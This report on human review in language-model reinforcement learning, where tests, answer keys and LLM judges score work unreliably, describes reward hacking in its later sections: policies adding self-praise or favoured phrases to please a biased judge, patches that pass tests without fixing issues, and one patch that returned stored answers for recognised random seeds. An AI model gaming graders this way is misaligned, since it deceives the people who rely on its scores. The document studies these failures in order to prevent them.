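# Human review in reinforcement learning where automated scoring is unreliable

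## Where people can enter a reinforcement learning loop

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve it at particular work, such as mathematics or programming.

Reinforcement learning depends on the score each attempt receives. A program can check whether a sum is right, but often no test, answer key or AI system can score how maintainable a piece of code will be over ten years in a way that an experienced programmer would trust. People then have to judge the work themselves. They cannot judge every attempt, so it matters where in the process they come in.

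### The training loop

A few terms first. The policy is the model in training. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, and the reward is the number that training uses to make that kind of rollout more or less likely. A grader is any automated scorer; a reviewer is always a person. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

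1. The training system draws a task and gives it to the policy.
2. The policy attempts it, usually several times. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A grader scores each rollout.
4. An update shifts the model's parameters slightly, so that high-scoring rollouts become more probable.
5. The cycle starts again with the changed policy.

A hypothetical team wants a model to fix issues in open-source software. Each task includes a code repository and a written issue, such as a report that the export function drops the last row of a table when the file lacks a final line break. The policy reads the code, edits it and submits a patch, which the team checks with tests the policy never saw. Some of these tests failed on the broken code and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass. Following *SWE-Master* (2026), the team gives a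 reward of 1 if the patch passes every test and 0 otherwise. *CodeLift* (2026) calls this all-or-nothing reward a standard recipe for software agents, and the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using test results as the main reward wherever a repository has tests. The team's reviewers are experienced maintainers, who decide which changes go into such projects.

*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small coding model on 256 rollouts per update, with eight rollouts for each of 32 tasks. It ran 200 updates in each of five rounds, or about 256,000 rollouts in all. Each update compares a rollout with the other seven on the same task. If three of the eight patches pass the tests, the update favours those three over the other five. If all eight receive the same reward, the group provides no learning signal and is dropped. If the grader wrongly passes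 a bad patch, the update therefore favours that patch over those that failed, and no later step in the loop corrects the error.

### Three kinds of grader

The main distinction is between rewards that come from fixed rules and rewards that come from a model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) makes the same distinction.

A verifier is a program that checks a rollout by fixed rules, such as unit tests or an answer key. People have to write the rules and make sure they match the task. Kim and colleagues automated much of this work. A language model wrote the issue, a reference fix and the tests, and a task counted as valid if the new tests failed before the fix and passed after it, while the existing tests stayed stable. That check shows that the tests and the reference fix agree with each other, but not that either matches what a maintainer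 would want. By Kim and colleagues' count, between 28% and 38% of the requirements in the task descriptions had a matching grading test, depending on the round.

A reward model learns from human judgments to predict a score. People must supply those judgments beforehand, usually by choosing the better of two outputs for the same task. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, only the difference between two rewards matters, so people do not have to rate on a consistent absolute scale.

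An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. The instruction people give it can be as short as one sentence, but the standard then depends on how the judge interprets that sentence. Developers often add a rubric, a written list of criteria. The judge assesses each criterion, and the system combines the results into one reward, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. The criteria may come from experts, from a model that derives them from expert answers, or from both people and models; *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists systems of each sort. Writing criteria by hand takes a lot of work. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, studied 24 investment-banking tasks, and experts had written between 67 and 128 yes-or-no criteria for each task.

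Reward models came to prominence before verifiers and rubrics. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on simulated robotics and Atari games without access to the true score. People watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and said which they preferred, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agents trained against the reward model. The agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which would have cost too much for people to score directly, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. With 700 comparisons, the robotics agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500, with more mixed results. People also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which had no obvious scoring formula, with about 900 comparisons in under an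 hour. Reward models then spread to language models, where early alignment work relied mainly on human comparisons of responses, according to *RubricHub* (2026). Verifiers took over for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Pan and colleagues argue that the older kind of human feedback suits broad qualities such as helpfulness but fits multi-step reasoning badly. Verifiers need tasks with a clear right answer, and rubrics are largely an attempt to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without one.

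### What makes a case judgment-dependent

A case is judgment-dependent if a competent person can assess its quality but no available grader can do so reliably. This status can change as new graders become available. For example, a case stops being judgment-dependent if a maintainer writes a test that captures what the old tests missed.

Often nobody has written the criterion down. A maintainer may reject the fix for the missing table row because it duplicates a helper function two files away. Nothing in the issue forbids this, and no test checks for it. Dücker and colleagues found the same problem in finance, where some criteria could be judged only with knowledge that their wording left out, such as accounting sign conventions.

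Desirable qualities can also conflict. For example, one patch might change three lines and fix the reported symptom. Another might rewrite the file reader and fix a family of related bugs, but risk breaking programs that relied on the old behaviour. A rubric can assign weights to both "keep the change small" and "fix the cause", but the right weights differ from issue to issue, and a maintainer finds them by looking at the issue.

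A grader can also be wrong because it lacks the deciding fact. For example, a project may plan to remove its export function in the next release, which makes a large rewrite of that function pointless, but the plan appears only in a mailing list. Dücker and colleagues tested an LLM judge that reads the record of an agent's actions but cannot open the spreadsheets and slides the agent produced. Six of the nine kinds of check in their rubrics depended on properties, such as the structure of formulas, that disappear when software converts a file to text or an image. Missing information is probably the easiest cause of unreliable grading to fix. The team's own judge, Gandalf, runs inside the agent's working environment and opens the files directly.

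The hardest cases are those on which experts disagree. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied proposed code changes ("PRs") in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Maintainers re-reviewed human-written patches that their projects had previously merged, and accepted only about 68%. Old issues and missing tools may account for some of the rejections, but METR also sees some subjectivity in the decisions. When standards vary this much, one reviewer's verdict reflects both the patch's quality and the reviewer's taste, and a reward based on that verdict trains for both.

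Under all four causes, someone with enough time can still tell good work from bad. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) distinguishes this situation, in which people can judge the work but not at the speed and volume of training, from one in which the work is too difficult for anyone to judge. Researchers have proposed other methods for the second situation, such as debate between models. In the first, a careful reviewer's verdict can serve as the standard for counting a grader's mistakes, and more review time improves that standard. Adding reviewers does not provide such a standard if no one can judge the work.

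### Five points of entry

The maintainers cannot review a quarter of a million rollouts, so the team has to choose where they spend their time. They can enter the loop at five points.

1. Before training, reviewers vet the tasks and the graders, looking for issues too vague to solve, tests that fail valid fixes and tests that a bad patch would pass.
2. Reviewers judge escalated cases, which are those that the system sends up to a person because the grader's score is doubtful.
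3. Reviewers supply the judgments from which the team builds a proxy reward, a grader's score that replaces their own verdict on the many rollouts they will never read.
4. During the run, reviewers audit a sample of rollouts, high-scoring ones included, to see whether reward and quality still rise together.
5. After the run, people decide whether the model is fit for release.

An hour of review affects more rewards at some of these points than at others. A maintainer who fixes a faulty test corrects the reward of every later rollout on that task. A verdict on an escalated case may change only one reward. A judgment used to train a proxy reward model can influence many thousands of rollouts, but the model may have learned it badly. An audit changes rewards only if someone acts on it by stopping the run or fixing the grader.

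### Counting errors and agreement

Wherever the team uses human review, it needs to know how often the grader is wrong and how reliable the reviewers are.

A false accept occurs when the grader passes work that a competent reviewer would reject. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 software issues, after allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions. A false reject occurs when the grader fails work that a competent reviewer would accept. In a small check, METR found this error on 1 of 27 issues.

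Such rates need a stated denominator. Suppose the team's tests pass 60 of 100 patches, and maintainers would reject 15 of those 60 and accept 2 of the 40 that failed. The 15 false accepts are 25% of the patches that passed. They are also 28% of the 53 patches that maintainers would reject, since 38 of the failed patches were bad too. A reader who confuses the two figures will misjudge the tests.

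False accepts and false rejects do different harm in training. A false accept makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever the bad patch did, including any trick that passes the tests without fixing the issue. Such tricks are a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the task was meant to require. A false reject pushes the policy away from sound work. If the tests reject every valid fix except the one their writer had in mind, the policy learns to guess that writer's solution.

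To compare two raters, whether two reviewers or a reviewer and a grader, the simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which they give the same verdict. It flatters raters when most cases fall in one class. Two people who accept nearly everything will agree nearly always, even if they never look at the patches. Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

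Chance agreement is what the two would reach if each kept their own overall rate of accepting but handed out the verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. Suppose two maintainers review the same 100 patches, most of them good:

| | Second maintainer accepts | Second maintainer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First maintainer accepts | 90 | 4 | 94 |
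| First maintainer rejects | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two maintainers agree on 92 of the 100 patches, so observed agreement is 0.92. Each accepts 94%, so by chance both would accept 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of the patches and both would reject 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, for a total chance agreement of 0.8872. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. It is low because the maintainers mostly disagree about which patches to reject. The table shows ten patches that at least one of them rejected, and both rejected only two of those. The 92% figure is therefore the wrong measure if the team wants reviewers to catch bad patches.

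The bankers in Dücker and colleagues' study had almost the same raw agreement, 92.1%, with a kappa of 0.82. The final labels, adjudicated by a senior reviewer, mark 66.3% of the criteria as met. With that split, chance agreement is only about 56%, so the bankers' agreement was well above chance. But raw agreement can hide a grader's failures. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with 66.3% of the final labels while missing all of the roughly 830 failures, and its kappa would be zero.

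Kappa also has a weakness when one class is rare, because it then depends on very few cases. If the two maintainers had jointly rejected four patches instead of two, and jointly accepted 88, raw agreement would still be 92% but kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.46. Since two patches out of a hundred can change kappa this much, the team should keep the full table of counts next to it.

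## Where automated scoring is known to fail

Researchers have compared the judgments of each kind of grader with those of experts. Software tests mostly err by passing bad patches, while answer keys tend to reject good answers that are expressed differently from the stored one. LLM judges make both kinds of error. Most of these comparisons use finished outputs, so they show how often a grader is wrong but not what a policy would learn from its mistakes.

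### Tests that pass patches maintainers reject

The hypothetical team relies on tests, and METR's study measured how much test results can differ from maintainers' decisions. METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two were from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one was from Sphinx, which builds documentation, and one was from pytest, a testing tool. They judged 296 patches written by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR added 31 that had failed to check whether the tests had rejected acceptable patches. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, much as they would in their own projects, and gave the main reason for any rejection.

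Maintainers accepted 68% of 47 human patches that had previously been merged. To allow for overly strict reviewers, METR treated this rate as the ceiling and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Before the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

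The adjusted figure depends on whether 68% is a fair ceiling. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the ceiling and exaggerated the gap. The gap persists even when nearly finished patches count as successes, so strictness about final details does not explain it. Maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and they judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every test-passing patch above that mark as a success, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

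Maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejection:

- The patch did not fix the issue, or the fix had bugs.
- The patch broke other code in the project.
- The code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

All three kinds of failure appeared in patches that had passed every test. Better tests could catch many failures of the first two kinds. For the missing table row, the team could add files with different line endings and check the other export formats. Tests help much less with the third kind, because a patch that duplicates a helper function behaves exactly like one that reuses it.

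The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. The tests were the same for every model, so the false-accept rate depends on the policy as well as the grader. A team that measures the rate before training cannot assume it will hold for the trained policy.

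METR lists several limits to its study. It covered one benchmark and one way of running the models as agents. Maintainers worked without their usual automated style checks and tests. The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better or worse.

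The low count of false rejects, 1 issue in 27, also needs careful interpretation because people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject valid fixes. A team that generates its own tests has no such screening unless it pays for it.

### Answer keys that reject a correct answer

A program that compares the policy's answer with an answer key can reject a correct answer written in a different form. If the key holds "1/2" and the program compares characters, it rejects "0.5" and "one half". The usual remedy is to convert both answers to a common form first. This works well for numbers but less well for names and phrases, which can vary in ways that nobody listed in advance.

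*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes preparing language models for the qualifying exam of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. One task was to list the companies that had joined each side of a dispute. Small differences between the model's version of a company's name and the stored version counted as errors. The researchers considered a similarity score, but with about 100 cases they could not set a sensible threshold, so they compared only the number of companies on each side. This avoids rejecting correct answers over small differences in names, but it accepts answers that have the right number of companies and the wrong names.

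The step that extracts the answer from the policy's output can also fail. For the exam's multiple-choice questions, Karp and colleagues told the models to reply with one letter, and a program took the first "a", "b" or "c" that stood alone. Bielik, a Polish model, nearly always added a justification. In Polish, "a" is also a word meaning "and" or "but", so if a reply explained before it answered, the program could record (a) whatever letter the model then chose.

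Partial credit would make such errors less severe, but many training systems avoid it. Cai, Wang and colleagues explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) that developers often reduce the verifier's output to 0 or 1 so that the policy has less room to game it. A correct answer in the wrong form then gets the same score as a nonsensical one.

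Software tests can reject correct work when they accept only one of several valid outputs. Suppose a fix for a missing row should also warn the user that the file is malformed, but the issue does not specify the wording. A test that checks for one exact sentence would reject every other sensible warning.

### LLM judges in law and medicine

An LLM judge can see that "0.5" and "1/2" are the same number, but a reference answer can still mislead it. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, collected questions about fire-safety law that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. GPT-4o answered them, and GPT-4o also served as the judge, marking each answer correct or incorrect against the agency's official reply. Two of the researchers then marked the answers themselves. They were not presented as legal specialists, but they had the official replies and the relevant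 statutes, and their kappa was 0.88. The table gives each combination as a share of all answers:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. It rejected 15% of the correct answers (10.8 out of 72.0) but accepted only about 3% of the incorrect ones (0.9 out of 28.0). Most false rejects occurred where the official reply was short, because the judge treated that reply as the complete standard and marked answers down for giving more specific detail. The rare false accepts were generic answers that left out something essential, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

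In the Polish exam, the judge erred in the opposite direction. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik each wrote a legal judgment on the same case, and the official examining committee marked all three. Karp and colleagues then gave the judgments to GPT-4o, together with criteria taken from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis. The passing mark was 50 out of 100.

| Author of the judgment | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee's mark for legal provisions | GPT-4o's mark for legal provisions |
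|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee found citations of articles that do not exist and, from GPT-4.1, a legal problem that the facts did not raise. GPT-4o gave each of the three scripts 28 of the 30 points for use of legal provisions. Its marks for language were much closer to the committee's, and almost all of the gap came from substance. The judgments read well enough that the committee's first impression was favourable, so a hurried human reviewer might have made the same mistake.

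Three scripts on one case are too few to establish an error rate, but they show two faults in GPT-4o's scoring. It inflated the marks, which is the less harmful fault for training because adding 50 points to every score changes nothing when an update compares rollouts on the same task. It also compressed the differences, with 5 points between its highest and lowest totals against the committee's 29, and ranked Claude's script above GPT-4.1's. If every rollout earns 28 points on a criterion, that criterion contributes nothing to the comparison, and smaller differences in style or structure decide which rollout scores highest.

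*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Thirteen of these studies reported raw agreement between a judge and experts, ranging from 0.66 to 0.96 with a median of 0.83. Agreement was lowest when the judge had to decide whether a medical term matched a concept exactly, too broadly, too narrowly or not at all, and highest when a group of four models scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. It was 0.89 for checks of single factual statements in hospital summaries and 0.73 for mental-health counselling, where the criteria are more subjective.

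These figures depend heavily on what counts as agreement. In one of the reviewed studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Requiring agreement with just one expert is a very lenient standard when experts disagree, because if they are split on a yes-or-no question, either answer will match at least one of them.

Across ten studies, kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. The judge with the lowest kappa still had a raw agreement of 0.80. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when it checked original medical concepts, but only 0.24 after researchers altered them. That drop is concerning for training because, as the policy changes, it will produce outputs unlike those used to validate the judge.

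Li and colleagues also describe how judges go wrong. Some reward fluent or assertive answers despite factual errors. In studies of diagnostic coding, judges confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones, which made the models under test look better than they were. One judge changed the matching problem it was supposed to grade, then graded the changed version. A judge from the same model family as the policy may share its blind spots and miss its errors.

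Much of this evidence comes from older models. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the judge in both legal studies and the most common judge in the medical review. Newer models may well make fewer errors, but results vary across tasks, which is a reason to check any judge on the specific task before relying on it.

### Rubric graders under training pressure

A rubric breaks a broad judgment into smaller ones, but an LLM usually still makes those judgments. Developers have reported policies that learned to raise their scores from LLM judges by writing longer answers, flattering the reader or praising their own work. These cases are hard to study because a real judge has many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of each answer.

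Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the biases themselves. One LLM judge scored each answer against the rubric. A second looked only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and added a bonus if it found one:

training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

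An answer that scores 0.4 on the rubric and praises itself earns 0.9, more than a plain answer that scores 0.8. The policy, a small model called Qwen3-4B, received only the combined reward, but the researchers tracked the rubric score and the bonus for self-praise separately to see which was growing.

Wang and colleagues tried four biases on each of two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, which contains health questions. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. They defined its start as the step at which the combined reward had diverged from the rubric score and the shortcut had become common among the top-scoring answers.

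| Dataset | Planted bias | How the shortcut looked | Starting step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | Polite or reassuring sign-offs | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | A favoured closing phrase | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | Repeated use of favoured words, such as "empower" | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | A fixed three-part layout | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | A closing claim that the answer meets the user's need | 460 |
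| VerInstruct | Self-praise | A postscript declaring that the answer follows the instructions | 478 |

The evidence of reward hacking is the spread of the same reassuring ending across unrelated questions. That ending would not look alarming in a single answer, since plenty of good health advice ends with a reassuring sentence.

The policy learned shortcuts sooner when they already tended to appear in good answers. Over the first 60 steps, the favoured words on VerInstruct were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and hacking began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and hacking through it did not begin until step 478. This is probably because ordinary training on good answers also reinforces whatever features come with them, so the policy produces those features more often and has more chances to receive the bonus. Hacking did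 not appear for tone on VerInstruct or format on HealthBench, but it might have in longer runs.

The policies also got worse at their tasks. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. This decline may not show up on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares pairs of answers, the VerInstruct policy scored 10.5 when trained with the self-praise bias and 8.5 when trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the LLM's comparisons favored some of the same habits.

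The experiment shows that a policy can find and exploit a bias within a few hundred steps, but not how often this happens with ordinary rubrics, because the researchers chose the biases and made the bonus large. The rubric score used to measure true quality also came from an LLM judge. Most of the analysis uses one small policy, and a more capable one might find shortcuts that are harder to describe.

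### Which errors matter for training

Some grader errors only slow training down, while others change what the policy learns. A short formula separates them. Take a pass/fail reward, and let r be a competent reviewer's verdict: 1 for good work and 0 for bad. Let a be the share of bad work that the grader passes and b the share of good work that it fails. Bad work then earns a on average, and good work earns 1 − b. Both cases fit one expression:

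expected observed reward = a + (1 − a − b)r

Suppose first that a and b are the same for every kind of rollout, so the errors don't depend on how the policy behaves. The first term then adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out when an update compares rollouts. The factor (1 − a − b) shrinks the difference between good and bad work but does not reverse it, as long as a + b is less than 1.

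The fire-safety judge has realistic error rates. It passes about 3% of wrong answers (a) and fails 15% of correct ones (b), so the factor 1 − a − b is about 0.82. Suppose the policy has two ways of answering a question, one correct 70% of the time and the other 40%. The judge would pass the first about 60% of the time and the second about 36%. The true gap of 30 points shrinks to about 25, but the better method still scores higher. Training needs roughly one and a half times as many rollouts to detect the difference equally reliably, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the gap.

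A team that knows the false-accept rate a and the false-reject rate b can correct for them. It subtracts a from each observed reward and divides by (1 − a − b), so that the result equals the true reward on average. Cai and colleagues derive a correction that is unbiased in this sense, and a second one that needs only the false-reject rate and was more stable under heavy noise. They estimate that rate during training through an appeals mechanism. Both corrections improved the trained models' reasoning, whether the noise was artificial or came from real verifiers' errors.

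The calculation changes when errors depend on something the policy can control. Suppose the team's hidden tests often reuse the example printed in the issue. Half of the policy's honest attempts produce an acceptable patch, and the tests have a = b = 0.05 on honest attempts, so they pass 50% of them. The policy can also write a patch that handles only the printed example, which it does at first in 1% of rollouts. Maintainers would reject every such patch, but the tests pass 90% of them.

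| | Shortcut in 1% of rollouts | Shortcut in 80% of rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that pass the tests | 50.4% | 82.0% |
| Patches that maintainers would accept | 49.5% | 10.0% |
| Bad patches that pass the tests | 6.7% | 80.6% |

At the start, the overall false-accept rate is 6.7% instead of 5%, a difference that an ordinary audit would probably miss. But the policy responds to the difference between the pass rates of the shortcut (90%) and honest work (50%), not to the overall rate. With 256 rollouts per update, a shortcut used in 1% of rollouts appears two or three times per update, and the update favours it whenever it passes and some honest attempts on the same task fail. By the second column, the team's main training measure has risen by more than 30 points, while the number of acceptable patches has fallen by four-fifths. This pattern, in which the proxy reward keeps rising as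 quality falls, is called over-optimization.

Correcting the rewards with a single pair of error rates would not help here, because it rescales every reward in the same way and the shortcut would still score higher than the alternatives. The team would have to change the tests or have someone identify the shortcut.

Real scoring errors are often partly random and partly systematic. The fire-safety judge's false rejects served above as an example of random noise, but many of them followed a pattern, because the judge marked down extra detail. A policy trained against it could learn to leave out detail that a reader needs. The mixture is different for poor code quality. Tests don't measure it, so training neither rewards nor punishes verbose code unless verbose patches happen to pass more often.

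### Case features that predict grader failure

A team can look for the following features before it has measured a grader's error rate. Each is a reason to check a case but doesn't prove that the score is wrong.

- The task has standards for how the work is done as well as for what it achieves. METR's maintainers rejected test-passing patches because they were verbose or ignored project conventions.
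- A change reaches code that the tests do not exercise. Some of the patches that METR studied solved the issue and broke something else.
- A correct answer can take several forms. Karp and colleagues had to give up comparing company names for this reason.
- The reference answer is much shorter than a full answer would be. This is where most of the false rejects occurred in the fire-safety questions that Chae and colleagues studied.
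- Experts disagree about similar cases. In the review by Li and colleagues, the judge whose agreement fell from 0.83 to 0.51 had looked reliable only under the more forgiving standard.
- The verdict turns on a fine distinction, such as whether a medical term is slightly too broad. The lowest raw agreement that Li and colleagues report came from a task of this kind.
- The text is fluent, but its value depends on whether its sources exist and apply. GPT-4o gave nearly full marks for legal provisions to exam scripts that earned zero from the committee in Karp and colleagues' study.
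- The grader gives almost the same score to outputs that an expert can easily tell apart, as GPT-4o did with those three scripts.
- Answers to unrelated tasks begin to share a phrase, a layout or a remark about their own quality. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, this was how the shortcuts showed themselves.

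## Checking tasks and graders before training

The features above suggest where a grader may fail, and a team can measure how often it does before training. People need to check the tasks, because a faulty task gives misleading rewards however good the policy is. They also need to judge a sample of the policy's outputs so the team can compare their verdicts with the grader's.

### An audit of SWE-bench Pro

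OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, shows how this vetting can work. It audits the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer and more realistic software tasks than those in SWE-bench Verified. The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks taken from the history of real repositories, and hidden tests grade each attempt.

An automated filter read the instructions, several models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then examined the flagged tasks in two separate ways.

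In the agent route, AI agents investigated each task inside its repository. They could run the tests, study failed attempts and check whether nearby code settled an apparent ambiguity. After several independent investigations of a task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgment.

In the human route, five experienced software engineers, trained on the defect categories and on difficult examples, reviewed each task. Each engineer first judged the task from its description, tests and reference solution, then consulted the automated analysis and assigned a label and a severity. They escalated disagreements and low-confidence cases for further review.

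The agent route found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agent route's defect categories in 74% of cases. The two differed most on tests with low coverage, which check too little of the requested change. Low coverage was the engineers' most common label for about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), while the agent route gave that label to about 30 (4.1%).

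Low test coverage is probably harder to notice than an unfair test. Reasonable patches fail an unfair test, and those failures are evidence of the problem. To notice a missing test, someone has to imagine a bad patch that perhaps nobody has submitted yet.

Both routes covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so the audit can't show how many of the other 445 are broken. It also doesn't cleanly compare people with machines, because a researcher made the final decisions in the agent route and the engineers could read the automated analysis. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

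### What each defect would teach a policy

SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark, so its defects distorted the scores of finished models. The same defects do more damage in training, when tests supply the reward, because the policy learns from them. OpenAI sorted the defects into four types, and examples from two later studies show what a policy could learn from each.

Overly strict tests require implementation details that the task never mentions. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a test that relies on a private method and a private flag, neither of which appears in the issue. Training on such a test rewards the model for guessing the original programmer's choices or remembering the original code.

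An underspecified prompt omits a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and a programmer could not reasonably infer. In one task that Zhang and colleagues examined, the tests required a second programming interface that the issue did not mention. Of 40 training attempts, 30 did what the issue asked and received no reward. The only rewarded attempt went beyond the request, so the training update favoured unrequested work.

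Low-coverage tests let incomplete fixes pass. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), who repaired the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found a task that asked for a new cache but tested only how the cache handled errors. A cache that stored nothing would have passed. A policy trained on such tasks can learn to write only the parts that tests usually check.

A misleading prompt points towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. In another task from Dan and colleagues, the instructions described a function that would receive one type of object, but the test passed it a different type. A policy that follows such instructions fails, and over many such tasks it could learn to give instructions less weight.

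The first two types cause false rejects, low coverage causes false accepts, and a misleading prompt can cause either. The repair depends on the error, since clarifying the issue can remove many false rejects, but fixing a false accept usually requires a new test.

### The same defects in training sets

Zhang and colleagues looked for these errors in SWE-Gym, a public collection of tasks for training coding agents. Two language models from different developers checked each assertion (a single condition that a test enforces). If either model flagged an assertion as possibly unfair, agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. The researchers counted the assertion as faulty only if it rejected a fix that a model rated as a reasonable reading of the issue. By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged had tests that could reject correct work.

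Faulty tasks often looked merely difficult. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that the untrained policy never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

Developers often drop tasks that a policy never solves, but this does little to reduce the harm from faulty tasks, because a group provides no learning signal when all eight rollouts fail. Faulty tasks that the policy sometimes solved made up 16.6% of the sample and 19.5% of the groups that changed the policy. In one of them, the hidden test required a warning with exact wording that the issue did not specify. All eight rollouts added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the original sentence passed.

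Auditing the tasks improved training. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of matched difficulty. Training on the audited set raised scores by 2.4 percentage points on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and by 2.7 points on the repaired SWE-bench Pro. Dropping the never-solved tasks instead of auditing raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 1.1 points but lowered the SWE-bench Pro score by 2.1. These are averages over three runs per set, and scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

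False accepts were also common. By a conservative count, about 26% of the distinct patches that passed the audited tasks' tests were wrong. New tests that caught roughly a quarter of these patches made no detectable difference to benchmark scores. However, some bad patches also pass the benchmarks' own tests, so the scores could not show whether the policy had started to write fewer of them.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched for false accepts by asking a language model to write patches that would pass without fixing the issue. He ran each passing patch alongside the reference fix and looked for differences in behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 58%, averaged over three runs.

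These rates may include some valid patches, because a patch can differ from the reference fix and still be valid. Counting only differences on inputs described in the issue lowers the rates to 8% and 22%. The attacking models also saw part of the reference fix, which a policy would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32% of tasks, counting all differences.

Rajan also checked attempts that developers had used as examples for an existing coding agent to imitate. The developers had kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests. Of 873 patches, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the issue described, and a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. One of these patches recognised the random seeds in the test and returned answers from a stored table. No person labelled the patches, and two further model reviews did not fully agree with the first,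 so the 6.9% is approximate.

### How to vet the tasks

These audits suggest that the hypothetical team should rely more on running the code than on asking a model about it, because running it gives better evidence. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block bad patches, 62% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix. An LLM judge then assessed whether the tests blocked the bad patches they targeted. Rajan could check 61 of its "yes" verdicts by running the tests, and 30 of them were wrong.

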